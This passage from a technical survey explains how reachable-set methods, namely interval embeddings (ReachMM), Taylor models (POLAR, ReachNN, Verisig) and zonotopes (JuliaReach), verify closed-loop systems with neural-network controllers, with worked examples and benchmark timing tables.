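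The convergence order of an inclusion function is the largest power $\alpha$ for which the excess stays below a constant times the box width to the power $\alpha$. The order is generally 1 for natural inclusion functions, 2 for Jacobian-based ones when the function is smooth, and infinite for the minimal inclusion function, which has no excess.

These orders describe the bound at one instant, and the excess in the reachable set can shrink more slowly. For example, suppose the rotation $\dot{x}_1 = x_2$, $\dot{x}_2 = -x_1$ starts from a square with half-width $r$. After one second, the true set extends to $1.38r$ in each coordinate, but the embedding system gives $2.72r$ even with the minimal inclusion function. The excess is proportional to $r$ because of the wrapping effect, which neither construction removes.

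A ReLU kink inside the box also brings the order back to 1. The bounds remain sound because the method never differentiates the network, but the kink opens a gap between the upper and lower affine bounds. For a neuron whose input ranges over $[-h, h]$, this gap is at least $h/2$ somewhere in the range, whatever the slope of the lower bound, so it shrinks only in proportion to the width of the box.

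In the linear example, suppose the earlier two-neuron ReLU network computes $u = -x_2$. If both neurons have the same lower slope, the box for $x_1$ tends at best to $[-r/2,\; r/2]$ instead of 0. Splitting the box restores the second order in every cell that no kink crosses. With tanh or sigmoid neurons, the gap between well-chosen lines shrinks with the square of the width, so the second order can hold everywhere.

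### Experiments with ReachMM

Jafarpour and colleagues ran their tests on a desktop processor and used CROWN to bound the network. A small example without a controller shows the trade-off between the inclusion functions. On a square with sides of 0.2, the natural inclusion function is exact for $(x_1 + x_2)^2$, while the corner-based one returns $[-0.12, 0.16]$ instead of $[0, 0.04]$. For $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, the corner-based function is exact and the natural one is too wide. The corner-based bounds took about 32 times as long to compute as the natural ones.

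The clearest comparison of the two constructions uses a nonlinear bicycle model with four state variables and a controller with two hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons. The initial box was 0.1 wide in position and 0.02 wide in heading and speed, and the horizon was 1.5 seconds. The separate analysis was fastest and least accurate, while the interconnection-based construction was more accurate and took slightly longer. The interaction-based construction was notably slower. It gave tighter sets at first but lost accuracy over longer horizons, which the paper attributes to looser Jacobian bounds as the boxes grew. Intersecting the two inclusion functions helped, since the result is at least as tight as either. A "mixed" version of the Jacobian bound also improved accuracy significantly with little extra computation. It moves one coordinate at a time away from the corner, so it needs most derivatives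 only over part of the box.

For the double integrator, the group used the discrete-time, interaction-based version with adaptive splitting. The initial box had sides of 0.5 and the horizon was five steps. Each tool ran with a coarse and a fine setting.

| Tool | Coarse: time, area of set | Fine: time, area of set |
|---|---|---|
| ReachMM | 0.103 s, 0.062 | 1.762 s, 0.0099 |
| Reach-LP, uniform cells | 0.212 s, 0.15 | 3.149 s, 0.010 |
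| Reach-LP, simulation-guided cells | 0.913 s, 0.53 | 2.164 s, 0.088 |
| ReachLipBnB | 0.956 s, 0.54 | 3.681 s, 0.012 |

ReachMM uses the same formula as Reach-LP for linear plants, so its lead over that tool must come from the splitting and the implementation. The run times also depend heavily on the set-up. Reach-LP with 16 cells took about 12 times as long here as in Everett and colleagues' own test on what appears to be the same problem.

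ReachMM also verified three problems from a 2022 tool competition, in which the controller holds each action for a whole control step. The interconnection-based construction extends directly to held actions, but the interaction-based one needs an additional error bound because a held action depends on the state at the last reading.

| Problem | Construction | ReachMM | POLAR | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
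| Cruise control, 5 s | interconnection | 0.398 s | 1.388 s | 0.255 s |
| Spacecraft docking, 40 s | interconnection | 0.243 s | 43.696 s | not attempted |
| TORA, 5 s | both, intersected | 5.586 s | 0.139 s | 0.690 s |

On TORA, ReachMM was 40 times slower than POLAR and had to track $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ as extra variables. It could not verify the competition's other problems. Jafarpour and colleagues blame the long horizons and the build-up of over-approximation error.

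The platoon test measures how run time grows with the number of state variables. Each vehicle moves in a plane and has four state variables. A neural network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons steers the leader around an obstacle, and the remaining vehicles each follow the one in front under a conventional controller. The initial positions are uncertain by 0.05 in each direction, and the horizon is 1.5 seconds.

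| Vehicles | State variables | Interconnection-based | Interaction-based | POLAR | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.297 s | 0.635 s | 9.352 s | 0.224 s |
| 4 | 16 | 0.399 s | 1.369 s | 14.182 s | 12.579 s |
| 9 | 36 | 0.574 s | 3.144 s | 43.428 s | 59.929 s |
| 20 | 80 | 0.999 s | 9.737 s | 316 s | failed |
| 50 | 200 | 2.420 s | 46.426 s | 4,256 s | failed |

With 200 state variables, the interaction-based construction was about 90 times faster than POLAR, even though the POLAR and JuliaReach runs left out the disturbances and the limit on acceleration. For nine vehicles, it also gave visibly tighter sets than the interconnection-based construction. The table compares only run times, so it does not show whether ReachMM's boxes are as tight as POLAR's sets. Since only the leader has a network, the test provides little evidence about plants with many neural controllers.

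### Later work

*immrax* (2024) moved these methods to JAX, a Python library for fast numerical computing. It automatically builds embedding systems from a plant's natural, Jacobian-based or mixed Jacobian-based inclusion function. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) applies the soundness theorem to a network that replaces a safety filter, which is a controller that corrects actions to keep the state in a safe set.

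*Automatic and Scalable Safety Verification using Interval Reachability with Subspace Sampling* (Gould, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2025), from the same group, tightens the box itself by automating the use of extra variables, as in the TORA test. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie in $[-1, 1]$ and the analysis also knows that $x_1 + x_2$ lies in $[1, 2]$. Subtracting one variable from the sum shows that neither can be negative, so both intervals shrink to $[0, 1]$. The tightest refinement of this kind requires two linear programs per variable. Gould and colleagues instead use interval arithmetic on a selected set of such relations, and prove that adding another variable never loosens the refined bounds. For a fixed number of extra variables, the amount of computation grows only quadratically with the number of original state variables.

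Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025), in *Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled Dynamical Embeddings*, let the faces turn with the system. They describe a set by conditions $\alpha(x - \mathring{x}) \le y$, where $\mathring{x}$ is a moving centre, the rows of $\alpha$ are the directions of the faces and $y$ holds their distances. A box that stays aligned with the axes keeps $\alpha$ fixed and changes $y$. For a linear system $\dot{x} = Ax$, choosing $\dot{\alpha} = -\alpha A$ gives

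$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\alpha(x - \mathring{x}) = -\alpha A(x - \mathring{x}) + \alpha A(x - \mathring{x}) = 0,$$

so the distances never need to grow, and the rotation above causes no wrapping at all. For a nonlinear system they use the linearisation in place of $A$, and the distances grow only to cover what it leaves out. Their theorem also admits right-hand sides with kinks, so it covers a closed loop with a ReLU controller. The linearisation of $f(x, \pi(x))$ already combines plant and controller, so their first-order effects can cancel before the method bounds anything.

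## How do polynomial models carry the link through the controller and the plant?

Most of the methods described so far start each control step from a set of states and keep no record of which initial state leads to which point in that set. A Taylor model keeps this record by expressing the state at every moment as a polynomial in the initial state, plus a remainder interval that covers the error. The action becomes a polynomial in the same variables, so the effects of plant and controller can cancel over many steps, including nonlinear effects that affine bounds leave out.

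### Arithmetic with polynomials and remainders

A Taylor model of a function $f$ over a box $D$ is a pair $(p, I)$ of a polynomial and an interval, with $f(z) \in p(z) + I$ for every $z$ in $D$. Its order $k$ is the highest degree the polynomial may have. To add two Taylor models, add the polynomials and add the intervals:

$$(p_f, I_f) + (p_g, I_g) = (p_f + p_g,\; I_f + I_g).$$

Multiplying two polynomials can produce terms of degree higher than $k$. Let $r_k$ be the sum of these terms, and let $B(p)$ be an interval that contains all values of $p$ on $D$. The product then has the polynomial $p_f\,p_g - r_k$ and the remainder

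$$I_f\,B(p_g) + B(p_f)\,I_g + I_f\,I_g + B(r_k).$$

The last term comes from truncation, which drops the high-degree terms from the polynomial and encloses them in an interval. The other three terms account for the errors of the two factors.

An early draft of POLAR by Huang and colleagues multiplies $1 - 0.5x^2 \pm 0.1$ by $x + 0.1x^4 \pm 0.2$ over $[-1, 1]$, with order 4. The polynomials multiply to

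$$x - 0.5x^3 + 0.1x^4 - 0.05x^6.$$

The last term has degree 6 and lies between −0.05 and 0, so it moves into the remainder. The errors of the factors contribute at most $0.1 \times 1.1 + 1 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.33$ in either direction. The product is therefore $x - 0.5x^3 + 0.1x^4$ plus the interval $[-0.38, 0.33]$. (The draft widens the interval to ±0.38 and misprints the polynomial.)

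Without truncation, the polynomials would soon become too large to handle. If the controller is a polynomial of degree 2, the degree of the polynomial that represents the state doubles at every step and reaches 1,024 after ten steps.

### A function of the initial state

In reachability analysis, the polynomial's variables represent the initial state $x_0$ throughout the run. For the one-variable plant $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$ with the controller $u_t = -0.5x_t$ and initial states in $[-1, 1]$, the first action is $-0.5x_0$, so the next state is $x_0 - 0.5x_0 = 0.5x_0$. After ten steps the state is $x_0/1024$, which gives the true half-width of about 0.001, compared with 57.7 from the separate analysis.

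Huang and colleagues prove that the models are correct for each initial state individually. If we insert $x_0$ into the polynomial and add the remainder, we get a small box that contains the state the system reaches from that $x_0$. The proof takes one control step at a time. If the model of the state is correct for $x_0$ at the start of a step, then so are the models of the action and of the plant's motion under that action.

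This assumes that the initial state determines everything that follows. A disturbance that varies over time is not a function of $x_0$, so the remainder usually has to bound its effect.

A continuous-time plant adds only one more variable to the polynomial, the time $\tau$ since the start of the control step. For the moving mass from earlier sections, with position $x_1$ and speed $x_2$, integrating the equations with a constant action gives the position $x_1 + \tau x_2 + \tfrac12\tau^2 u$. Substituting the controller $u = -0.4x_1 - x_2$ turns this into

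$$(1 - 0.2\tau^2)\,x_1 + (\tau - 0.5\tau^2)\,x_2,$$

which is valid at every moment of the step. If the analysis continues in this way for ten steps without returning to boxes, it gets the exact half-widths of 0.0015 and 0.0013. There is no wrapping, because the polynomial describes the rotated and sheared set exactly. For nonlinear plants, a tool such as Flow* computes a polynomial in $x_0$ and $\tau$ that approximates the motion, and puts whatever the polynomial misses into the remainder.

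The remainder does not benefit from the link. Suppose the model of the linear controller has an error of ±0.001. The state's remainder enters the next step twice, once directly and once through the action, and interval arithmetic treats the two as unrelated. The remainder's half-width therefore grows from $h$ to $1.5h + 0.001$ at each step and reaches 0.113 after ten steps. With the link intact, it would change to $0.5h + 0.001$ at each step and never exceed 0.002. Taylor models treat the state and action as unrelated only in the remainder, so they work well as long as the remainder stays small.

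Using a single representation for the plant and the controller also matters. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* points out that converting between set types loses dependency information in each control cycle.

### Fitting a polynomial to the whole network

Flow* already provided Taylor models for the plant, so only the controller still needed one. The method Dutta and colleagues published in 2019 treats the network as a black box at first. At the start of each control step, it samples states from a box around the current set, evaluates the network at each sample and fits a polynomial by least squares. It fits a linear polynomial first, then a quadratic one to the residuals. A penalty on large coefficients keeps the later calculations manageable.

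A regression says nothing about states between the samples, so the method must also prove how far the network can be from the polynomial. Computing this distance exactly is a mixed-integer nonlinear problem, which was too large for the solvers of the time even with tiny networks. Dutta and colleagues split it into two parts:

1. Cover the input box with smaller boxes and replace the polynomial in each with its tangent plane. Each small box grows outwards from a sample point for as long as interval bounds confirm that plane and polynomial differ by at most a chosen tolerance.
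2. Find the largest difference in either direction between the network and these planes, using the same kind of search as Sherlock. Binary variables encode which plane applies and which ReLUs are active.

The sum of the tolerance and the largest difference is a proven bound on the error.

For the TORA polynomial given earlier, the proven error was 0.0178. Over the full 20 steps, the largest error was 0.068. After a tenth of a second, the computed set was between 0.10 and 0.11 wide in every coordinate, hardly wider than the initial box.

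Proving the error bound takes longer than fitting the polynomial by regression. In the ten benchmarks, fitting never took more than 2.7% of the total time, while proving the bound took between 1% and 93%. But in seven of the ten, computing the plant's reachable sets with Flow* took more than half of the time.

Huang and colleagues object that methods of this kind cannot handle more than a few inputs because they have to sample the input space. This is partly right for regression. A quadratic polynomial in 17 variables has only 171 coefficients, and Dutta and colleagues need fewer small boxes because they write the polynomial as a sum of parts with few variables each. They computed reachable sets for a quadrotor model with 17 state variables over ten seconds. However, the initial box was at most 0.01 wide, and eight of the variables started from a single value. A larger box needs a polynomial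 of higher degree or leaves a larger error, and covering the box with tangent planes then takes many more pieces. Dutta and colleagues name large initial sets as a limitation, along with trajectories that move apart before they converge.

### Bernstein polynomials of the whole network

The regression method relies on the ReLU's straight pieces. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, looked for a method that would work with any common activation function, or with several in the same network. They used Bernstein polynomials, which need only the function's values at evenly spaced points. In one variable on $[0, 1]$, the Bernstein polynomial of degree $d$ for a function $g$ is

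$$\sum_{j=0}^{d} g\!\left(\tfrac{j}{d}\right)\binom{d}{j}\,z^j(1-z)^{d-j}.$$

This polynomial is a weighted average of the values of $g$. The weights are the probabilities of getting $j$ heads in $d$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $z$, so the values of $g$ at points near $z$ get the most weight. If $g$ is continuous, the polynomial approximates it as closely as desired when the degree is high enough.

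With several inputs, the evenly spaced points form a grid. A polynomial of degree 3 in each variable requires 16 grid points for two inputs and almost 17 million for twelve.

The error bound relies on a Lipschitz constant $L$, a number such that the network's output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. The method multiplies a bound for each layer to get one for the whole network. It then cuts the input box into cells and compares the network with the polynomial at the centre of each. Within a cell, neither can change by more than $L$ times the distance from the centre, so the largest difference at the centres plus an allowance for the cell size is a valid error bound. To keep the allowance below $\delta$ for a box with sides $w$ and $n$ inputs, each side needs about

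$$\frac{L\,w\,\sqrt{n}}{\delta}$$

cells. With $L = 5$, $w = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this makes about 5,000 cells for two inputs, 660,000 for three and 100 million for four.

The 2019 tests of ReachNN covered six plants with two to four state variables, each with four controllers. ReachNN proved that the system reaches its goal in 16 of the 24 cases, including several with mixed activation functions that no competing tool could handle. But it was sometimes slow. It took 7,842 seconds for the ReLU controller on TORA, compared with 33 for the regression method, and ran for nine hours on one sigmoid controller without finding a proof.

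The polynomials were more accurate than these results suggest. For one plant, sampling indicated real errors of about $10^{-12}$ for the ReLU network and $10^{-4}$ for the sigmoid and tanh networks over a box with sides of 0.2. The error bounds that ReachNN could prove for the same controllers were between 0.009 and 0.02. Almost all of the difference came from the crude Lipschitz argument.

The group also tried changing the controller. Their original network for an inverted pendulum on a cart had an estimated Lipschitz constant of 874.5, and the error bound became too large by the tenth step. They trained a replacement to imitate it with a penalty on the Lipschitz constant, which fell to 14.7. The new controller stabilised the pendulum about as well, and its computed sets were much tighter. This approach requires that the designer can still replace the network.

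### Working through the network layer by layer

A network is a composition of simple functions, and each activation function has only one input. A method that approximates the activations one at a time therefore needs no grid over the state space.

*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and Alur, 2018) uses the fact that the sigmoid $\sigma$ solves the quadratic differential equation $\sigma' = \sigma(1 - \sigma)$, so a reachability tool can treat the network as an additional part of the plant. The tool must then solve a differential equation for each neuron, and Huang and colleagues report that the approach does not scale beyond very small systems. *Verisig 2.0* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues) passes Taylor models directly through the layers of networks with tanh or sigmoid activations. It slows the growth of the remainder with preconditioning, which changes the coordinates so that the remainder box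 fits better, and shrink wrapping, which absorbs the remainder into slightly enlarged polynomial coefficients.

A Taylor expansion can replace an activation function only if the function has derivatives, which rules out a ReLU whose input can change sign. The expansion can also be very inaccurate far from its centre. POLAR addresses both problems by also using Bernstein polynomials for individual neurons. The 2022 version processes each layer as follows.

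1. Multiply the incoming Taylor models by the weights and add the biases. This gives a Taylor model in $x_0$ for the input of each neuron.
2. Bound each of these models to find the interval $[a, b]$ of inputs the neuron can receive.
3. Approximate the activation function on $[a, b]$ by its Taylor expansion around the centre, if it has one, and by a Bernstein polynomial of the same order. Bound the error of each.
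4. Insert the neuron's input model into each polynomial, using Taylor model arithmetic, and add the error bound.
5. Keep the version with the smaller remainder and pass it to the next layer.

The polynomials have to be compared after the incoming model is inserted in the fourth step, because the one with the smaller approximation error can end up with the larger remainder. Huang and colleagues give an example of this with a sigmoid. The incoming model has a remainder too, and the polynomial's slope determines how much of it gets through.

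A Bernstein polynomial of order $k$ for a single neuron needs only $k + 1$ values of the activation function, however many inputs the network has. The number of state variables still affects the amount of computation, because the models are polynomials in $x_0$. A polynomial of degree 4 in 12 variables can have 1,820 coefficients, whereas a Bernstein grid of degree 4 over the same variables has 244 million points.

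### The ReLU and the running example

For most activation functions, POLAR bounds the error of the Bernstein polynomial in the same way as ReachNN, by sampling with a Lipschitz constant, but now in one dimension. For the ReLU there is an exact formula. The ReLU is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards, and the Bernstein polynomial $p$ of a convex function is never below it. The slope of $p$ always lies between 0 and 1. To the left of zero, where the ReLU is flat, the gap between the two can therefore only grow, and to the right of zero, where the ReLU has slope 1, the gap can only shrink. It is largest at zero, so

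$$p(x) - p(0) \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \;\le\; p(x).$$

In the running example, $x_{t+1} = x_t - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t)$ with initial states in $[-1, 1]$, order 1 gives $p(x) = (x+1)/2$ and an error of at most $p(0) = 1/2$. The next state is then

$$x - \frac{x+1}{2} + \Big[0, \tfrac12\Big] = \frac{x-1}{2} + \Big[0, \tfrac12\Big],$$

which lies in $[-1, 0.5]$. This is the same set as for affine bounds with a shared slope.

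For order 2, the values of the ReLU at −1, 0 and 1 give $p(x) = (x+1)^2/4$, and the error is at most 1/4. The next state is

$$x - \frac{(x+1)^2}{4} + \Big[0, \tfrac14\Big] = -\frac{(x-1)^2}{4} + \Big[0, \tfrac14\Big].$$

The polynomial part ranges from −1 to 0, so the computed set is $[-1, 0.25]$. A tool benefits from the higher order only if it computes this range accurately. If it expands the square and applies interval arithmetic to $-0.25 + 0.5x - 0.25x^2$, it gets an upper bound of 0.25 for the polynomial part instead of 0, and the computed set is $[-1, 0.5]$ again.

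| Order | Largest error, $p(0)$ | Computed next set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | [−1, 0.5] |
| 2 or 3 | 0.25 | [−1, 0.25] |
| 4 | 0.1875 | [−1, 0.1875] |
| 100 | about 0.04 | [−1, 0.04] |
| True set | | [−1, 0] |

The error falls only as $0.4/\sqrt{k}$ in the polynomial order $k$, so halving it requires four times the order. Affine bounds with a lower slope of 1 give the exact set, which no finite polynomial order does. A polynomial cannot reproduce the kink, and a single polynomial with an interval around it is less flexible than two lines with different slopes.

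Carrying the order-2 model forward a second step gives $[-1.05, 0.26]$. The computed set grows slightly, even with exact polynomial ranges and no truncation, because the remainder of 1/4 enters through the state and again through the action. Dropping the dependence on $x_0$ and restarting from the interval $[-1, 0.25]$ would give $[-1, 0.16]$. Keeping a record of the initial state can therefore give a looser bound, at least in one dimension, where starting from an interval causes no wrapping.

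### Symbolic remainders

The same kind of loss occurs between the layers of a network. Suppose one layer copies an error $e$ into two neurons and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The error should vanish, but interval arithmetic gives $\pm 2e$.

POLAR avoids this with symbolic remainders, a technique that Flow* already used for differential equations. Let $W_i$ be the weights of layer $i$, and let $Q_i$ contain the linear coefficients of its activation polynomials. An incoming remainder $I$ passes through the linear part of two layers as

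$$Q_2 W_2\,Q_1 W_1\,I.$$

Ordinary Taylor model arithmetic computes an interval for $Q_1 W_1 I$ and then multiplies that interval by $Q_2 W_2$. POLAR multiplies the matrices first and applies the product to $I$ at the end. In the example with the copied error, this product is zero. POLAR handles the new error from each layer in the same way. Contributions from the nonlinear terms still become intervals immediately, because a matrix cannot represent them. The matrix products make the running time quadratic in the number of layers instead of linear.

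The early draft of POLAR works through a small sigmoid network with two hidden layers of two neurons each. With plain Taylor expansions, the remainder reaches about $10^{23}$ in the first hidden layer, although a sigmoid's output always lies between 0 and 1. With Bernstein polynomials, the final remainder is ±0.132, and symbolic remainders reduce it to ±0.069. Even then, the result keeps little of the link between state and action. The inputs carry remainders of ±0.1 and ±0.2, and the output polynomial varies by only about ±0.012 over the initial set, so most of the uncertainty about the output is in the remainder.

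### POLAR against the other tools in 2022

Huang and colleagues tested the published version on 28 combinations of plant and controller. The task in each was to prove that the system reaches a target set. The table below shows a selection, with times in seconds. "Unknown" means the tool produced no proof, and a dash means it cannot handle that type of controller. ReachNN* is a later version of ReachNN that uses a graphics processor, and the Sherlock column gives results for the regression method.

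| Problem | State variables | Controller (hidden layers × neurons) | POLAR | ReachNN* | Sherlock | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | ReLU, 2 × 20 | 13 | 29 | 42 | – |
| 1 | 2 | tanh, 2 × 20 | 25 | unknown | – | 70 |
| 3 | 2 | tanh, 2 × 20 | 38 | 139 | – | 54 |
| 5 | 3 | ReLU, 3 × 100 | 5 | 117 | 15 | – |
| 5 | 3 | sigmoid, 3 × 100 | 25 | 41 | – | 280 |
| 6 (TORA) | 4 | ReLU, 3 × 20 | 19 | 1,130 | 35 | – |
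| 6 (TORA) | 4 | sigmoid, 3 × 20 | 30 | 13,350 | – | 121 |
| Cruise control | 6 | tanh, 3 × 20 | 312 | unknown | – | 5,045 |
| Attitude control | 6 | sigmoid, 3 × 64 | 194 | – | – | unknown |
| Quadrotor | 12 | sigmoid, 3 × 64 | 1,271 | – | – | unknown |

POLAR proved all 28 properties. Sherlock proved all six properties with pure ReLU controllers, Verisig 2.0 proved 13 of the 16 it could handle, and ReachNN* proved 20 of 25. NNV, which passes on an output range when the plant is nonlinear, proved none.

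The paper reports that POLAR was on average 8 times faster than the next fastest tool, and up to 71 times faster. The largest speedup was on a TORA controller with mixed activations. ReachNN* was the only other tool that could handle this problem, but it ran out of memory and had to run on a different machine. Verisig 2.0 ran on a single processor core in the tests, although its developers had written it to run in parallel. Neither the change of machine nor the single core affects which tools produced a proof.

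In the attitude problem, three torques control a rotating rigid body. The initial box was 0.01 wide in each of the six state variables. POLAR covered 30 control steps in about 200 seconds, and its sets stayed close to the simulated trajectories. Verisig 2.0 crashed after a few steps because its remainder grew too fast. NNV split the state space extensively and reached step 25 before it ran out of memory.

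The quadrotor started from a much larger set, with three position and three velocity variables each between −0.4 and 0.4 and the other six at zero. It had to bring its altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 within 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. POLAR proved this in about 21 minutes. Verisig 2.0 needed more than five hours for the first three steps, and on the fourth its remainders for the controller's output reached $10^{15}$. NNV ran out of memory on the first step. Verisig 2.0 also uses Taylor models, so this result shows that using them is not enough and that success depends on controlling the remainder.

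The method in the early draft used only Bernstein polynomials for the activations and could not verify the second benchmark with a sigmoid controller, which ReachNN* and Verisig 2.0 both verified. The published version, which can also use a Taylor expansion, verified it in 10 seconds. According to the draft, methods based on Taylor models can be sensitive to settings such as the order and the time step.

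Wang and colleagues later extended the approach in POLAR-Express.

### What each technique contributes

To separate the effects of symbolic remainders and Bernstein polynomials, Huang and colleagues ran the quadrotor problem with each technique on or off. They measured the width of the altitude's remainder after 50 steps. In the next table, the radius is half the width of the initial set in each uncertain coordinate, and "failed" means that the analysis did not complete all 50 steps.

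| Radius | Order | Taylor only | With Bernstein | With symbolic remainders | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.00075 | 0.00068 | 0.00013 | 0.00012 |
| 0.1 | 2 | failed | 0.010 | 0.0023 | 0.0011 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.0018 | 0.0017 | 0.00022 | 0.00022 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.0090 | 0.0078 | 0.0019 | 0.0016 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.0050 | 0.0047 | 0.00092 | 0.00081 |
| 0.4 | 4 | failed | failed | failed | 0.037 |

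Most of the improvement comes from symbolic remainders. In cases where plain Taylor models complete the run, symbolic remainders make the remainder five to eight times smaller. Bernstein polynomials reduce it by only about 4 to 13% in the same cases, which is less than the paper's description of the improvement as significant suggests. They matter when the analysis is close to failing. With a radius of 0.4, only the combination of both techniques completed the run, and it used Bernstein polynomials for only 3% of the neuron evaluations. On the easiest settings, with symbolic remainders switched on, POLAR never chose Bernstein polynomials.

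The controller in this test has sigmoid neurons, which always have a Taylor expansion. Bernstein polynomials matter more than the table shows for ReLU neurons whose inputs can change sign, because those neurons have no Taylor expansion to use instead.

Tighter remainders also save time, even though they take extra calculations. With a radius of 0.2 and order 4, the run took 761 seconds with plain Taylor models and 396 seconds with both techniques.

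### The width of the initial set

The most serious limit is the size of the initial set. With both techniques and order 4, the quadrotor runs gave the following results.

| Radius of initial set | Time | Remainder width after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 270 s | 0.000062 |
| 0.1 | 304 s | 0.00019 |
| 0.2 | 396 s | 0.00081 |
| 0.4 | 1,271 s | 0.037 |

The last doubling of the radius triples the time and makes the remainder about 46 times wider. The remainder is then 0.037 wide, almost a third of the 0.12 width of the target range for the altitude.

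Part of this comes from truncation. An order-4 model moves terms of degree 5 and above into the remainder, and doubling the width of the box multiplies a degree-5 term by 32. The larger remainder widens the input interval of every neuron, which makes the activation polynomials less accurate and enlarges the remainder further. Huang and colleagues add that a larger initial set requires more terms to describe how the state depends on its starting point, and that this problem was already known for plants without a neural controller.

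Network size was less of an obstacle. With a radius of 0.05, POLAR verified the quadrotor with controllers of two to five layers and 64 to 200 neurons per layer, and Huang and colleagues report that the running time scaled well with both depth and width.

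## Where is the link lost again in methods that try to keep it?

A Taylor model keeps the link between state and action in its polynomial but loses it in its remainder. Other methods describe the state set and the action set with shared variables, and they lose part of the link whenever they replace a shared variable with a new one. This can happen when a tool converts one kind of set into another, simplifies a set that has become too complicated, or starts a new step from a box.

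### Sets with shared variables

A zonotope consists of a centre $c$ and several fixed vectors $g_j$, the generators, each multiplied by its own variable between −1 and 1:

$$c + \sum_j \zeta_j\, g_j, \qquad \zeta_j \in [-1, 1].$$

Multiplying a zonotope by a matrix changes its centre and generators but not its variables, so passing it through a linear plant adds no error.

For the linear controller $u = -0.5x$ with $x$ in $[-1, 1]$, we can write $x = \zeta_1$ and $u = -0.5\zeta_1$. The pair $(x, u)$ has a single generator, $(1, -0.5)$, so it forms a line segment. With the plant $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$, the next state is $0.5\zeta_1$, which has the correct half-width of 0.5. If a method renames the variable in the action, so that $u = -0.5\zeta_2$, the action still has the right range, but the pair now has two generators, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, -0.5)$, which span a rectangle. The next state becomes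 $\zeta_1 - 0.5\zeta_2$, with a half-width of 1.5, the same as in the separate analysis.

Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, prevent such renaming by giving every variable a permanent number, so that the software recognises it wherever it reappears. When a ReLU's input lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, they enclose its graph in a parallelogram:

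$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \alpha z + \beta + \beta s_{\text{new}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{u}{u - l}, \qquad \beta = -\frac{\alpha l}{2}.$$

The new variable $s_{\text{new}}$ stands for the error. It gets a number too, so later steps can cancel errors against one another.

The same idea works for nonlinear plants. One example is $x_{t+1} = \sin(x_t) - u_t + 0.1w_t$, where $w_t$ is a disturbance between −1 and 1. Over the initial interval $[0, 1]$, the sine becomes $0.45 + 0.42s_1 + 0.03s_4$ and the controller becomes $0.1 + 0.2s_1 - 0.1s_2$. Subtracting the controller from the sine reduces the coefficient of the shared variable $s_1$ to 0.22, and the next state has a half-width of 0.45. Bounding the sine and the controller separately would give 0.85.

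Shared variables also help when a tool simulates the plant in steps shorter than the control step. Suppose $x_1 = -x_0 + u$ and $x_2 = -x_1 + u$, with $x_0$ and the held action $u$ both in $[-1, 1]$. The action cancels, so $x_2 = x_0$ and the correct range for $x_2$ is $[-1, 1]$. A calculation that treats the two appearances of $u$ as unrelated gives $[-3, 3]$.

### Taylor models for the plant, zonotopes for the network

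Taylor models suit differential equations, and zonotopes can be propagated quickly through large networks. A tool that uses both has to convert in each direction at every control step, and in general neither conversion is exact. To get back to a Taylor model, tools usually enclose the set in a box first, which drops all relations between the coordinates. In *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (2022), Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe instead use a "structured" zonotope. For $n$ coordinates, it has $n$ generators that may point in any direction and $n$ more that lie along the axes.

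1. Evaluate the state's Taylor model at the moment when the controller reads the state, and split its polynomial into a linear and a nonlinear part.
2. Use the linear coefficients as the freely pointing generators. Bound the nonlinear part by interval arithmetic, add the remainder, and represent the resulting box by the generators along the axes.
3. Pass this zonotope through the network to get a zonotope of actions.
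4. Reduce the zonotope of actions to the structured form and convert it to a Taylor model. This conversion is exact, because the free generators become a linear polynomial and the generators along the axes become the remainder.
5. Combine the action's Taylor model with the state's original Taylor model, and run the plant analysis until the next reading.

Their worked example starts from the polynomials

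$$0.6x_1^2 - 0.5x_1 + 0.4x_2 + 1.7 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.6x_2^2 + 0.3x_1 + 0.8x_2 + 1.2.$$

Each squared term lies in $[0, 0.6]$, which is $0.3 \pm 0.3$. The zonotope therefore has centre $(2, 1.5)$ and generators $(-0.5, 0.3)$, $(0.4, 0.8)$, $(0.3, 0)$ and $(0, 0.3)$. Its area is 4.84, and the smallest box around it has an area of 6.72.

The procedure uses the zonotope only to find the actions. In the last step, it continues the plant analysis from the original polynomial, including its nonlinear terms, so the state variables stay related to one another from one control step to the next.

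The link from state to action is still missing. As the algorithm is written, the action's Taylor model has its own variables, one for each action, so combining it with the state's model amounts to the renaming above. For $u = -0.5x$, the next state again has a half-width of 1.5. Trapiello and colleagues make the same criticism, that the method keeps first-order relations in the conversions but breaks those between the controller's input and output. Schilling and colleagues accurately call the error they aim to reduce the wrapping effect. This also explains why Wang and colleagues could class Schilling and colleagues' tool, JuliaReach, as a range method.

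JuliaReach was nevertheless the first tool to analyse every benchmark problem in the 2021 ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. The next table compares it with Sherlock, which here means the regression method of Dutta and colleagues.

| Problem | State variables | Actions | Control steps | Sherlock | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 4 | 2 | 50 | 526 s | 93 s (24 cells) |
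| TORA | 4 | 1 | 20 | 30 s | 2,040 s (many cells) |
| Cruise control | 6 | 1 | 50 | 4 s | 1 s |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 | 20 | 1 s | 1 s |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 2 | 20 | stopped after 6 s | 4 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 6 | 20 | stopped after 169 s | 29 s |

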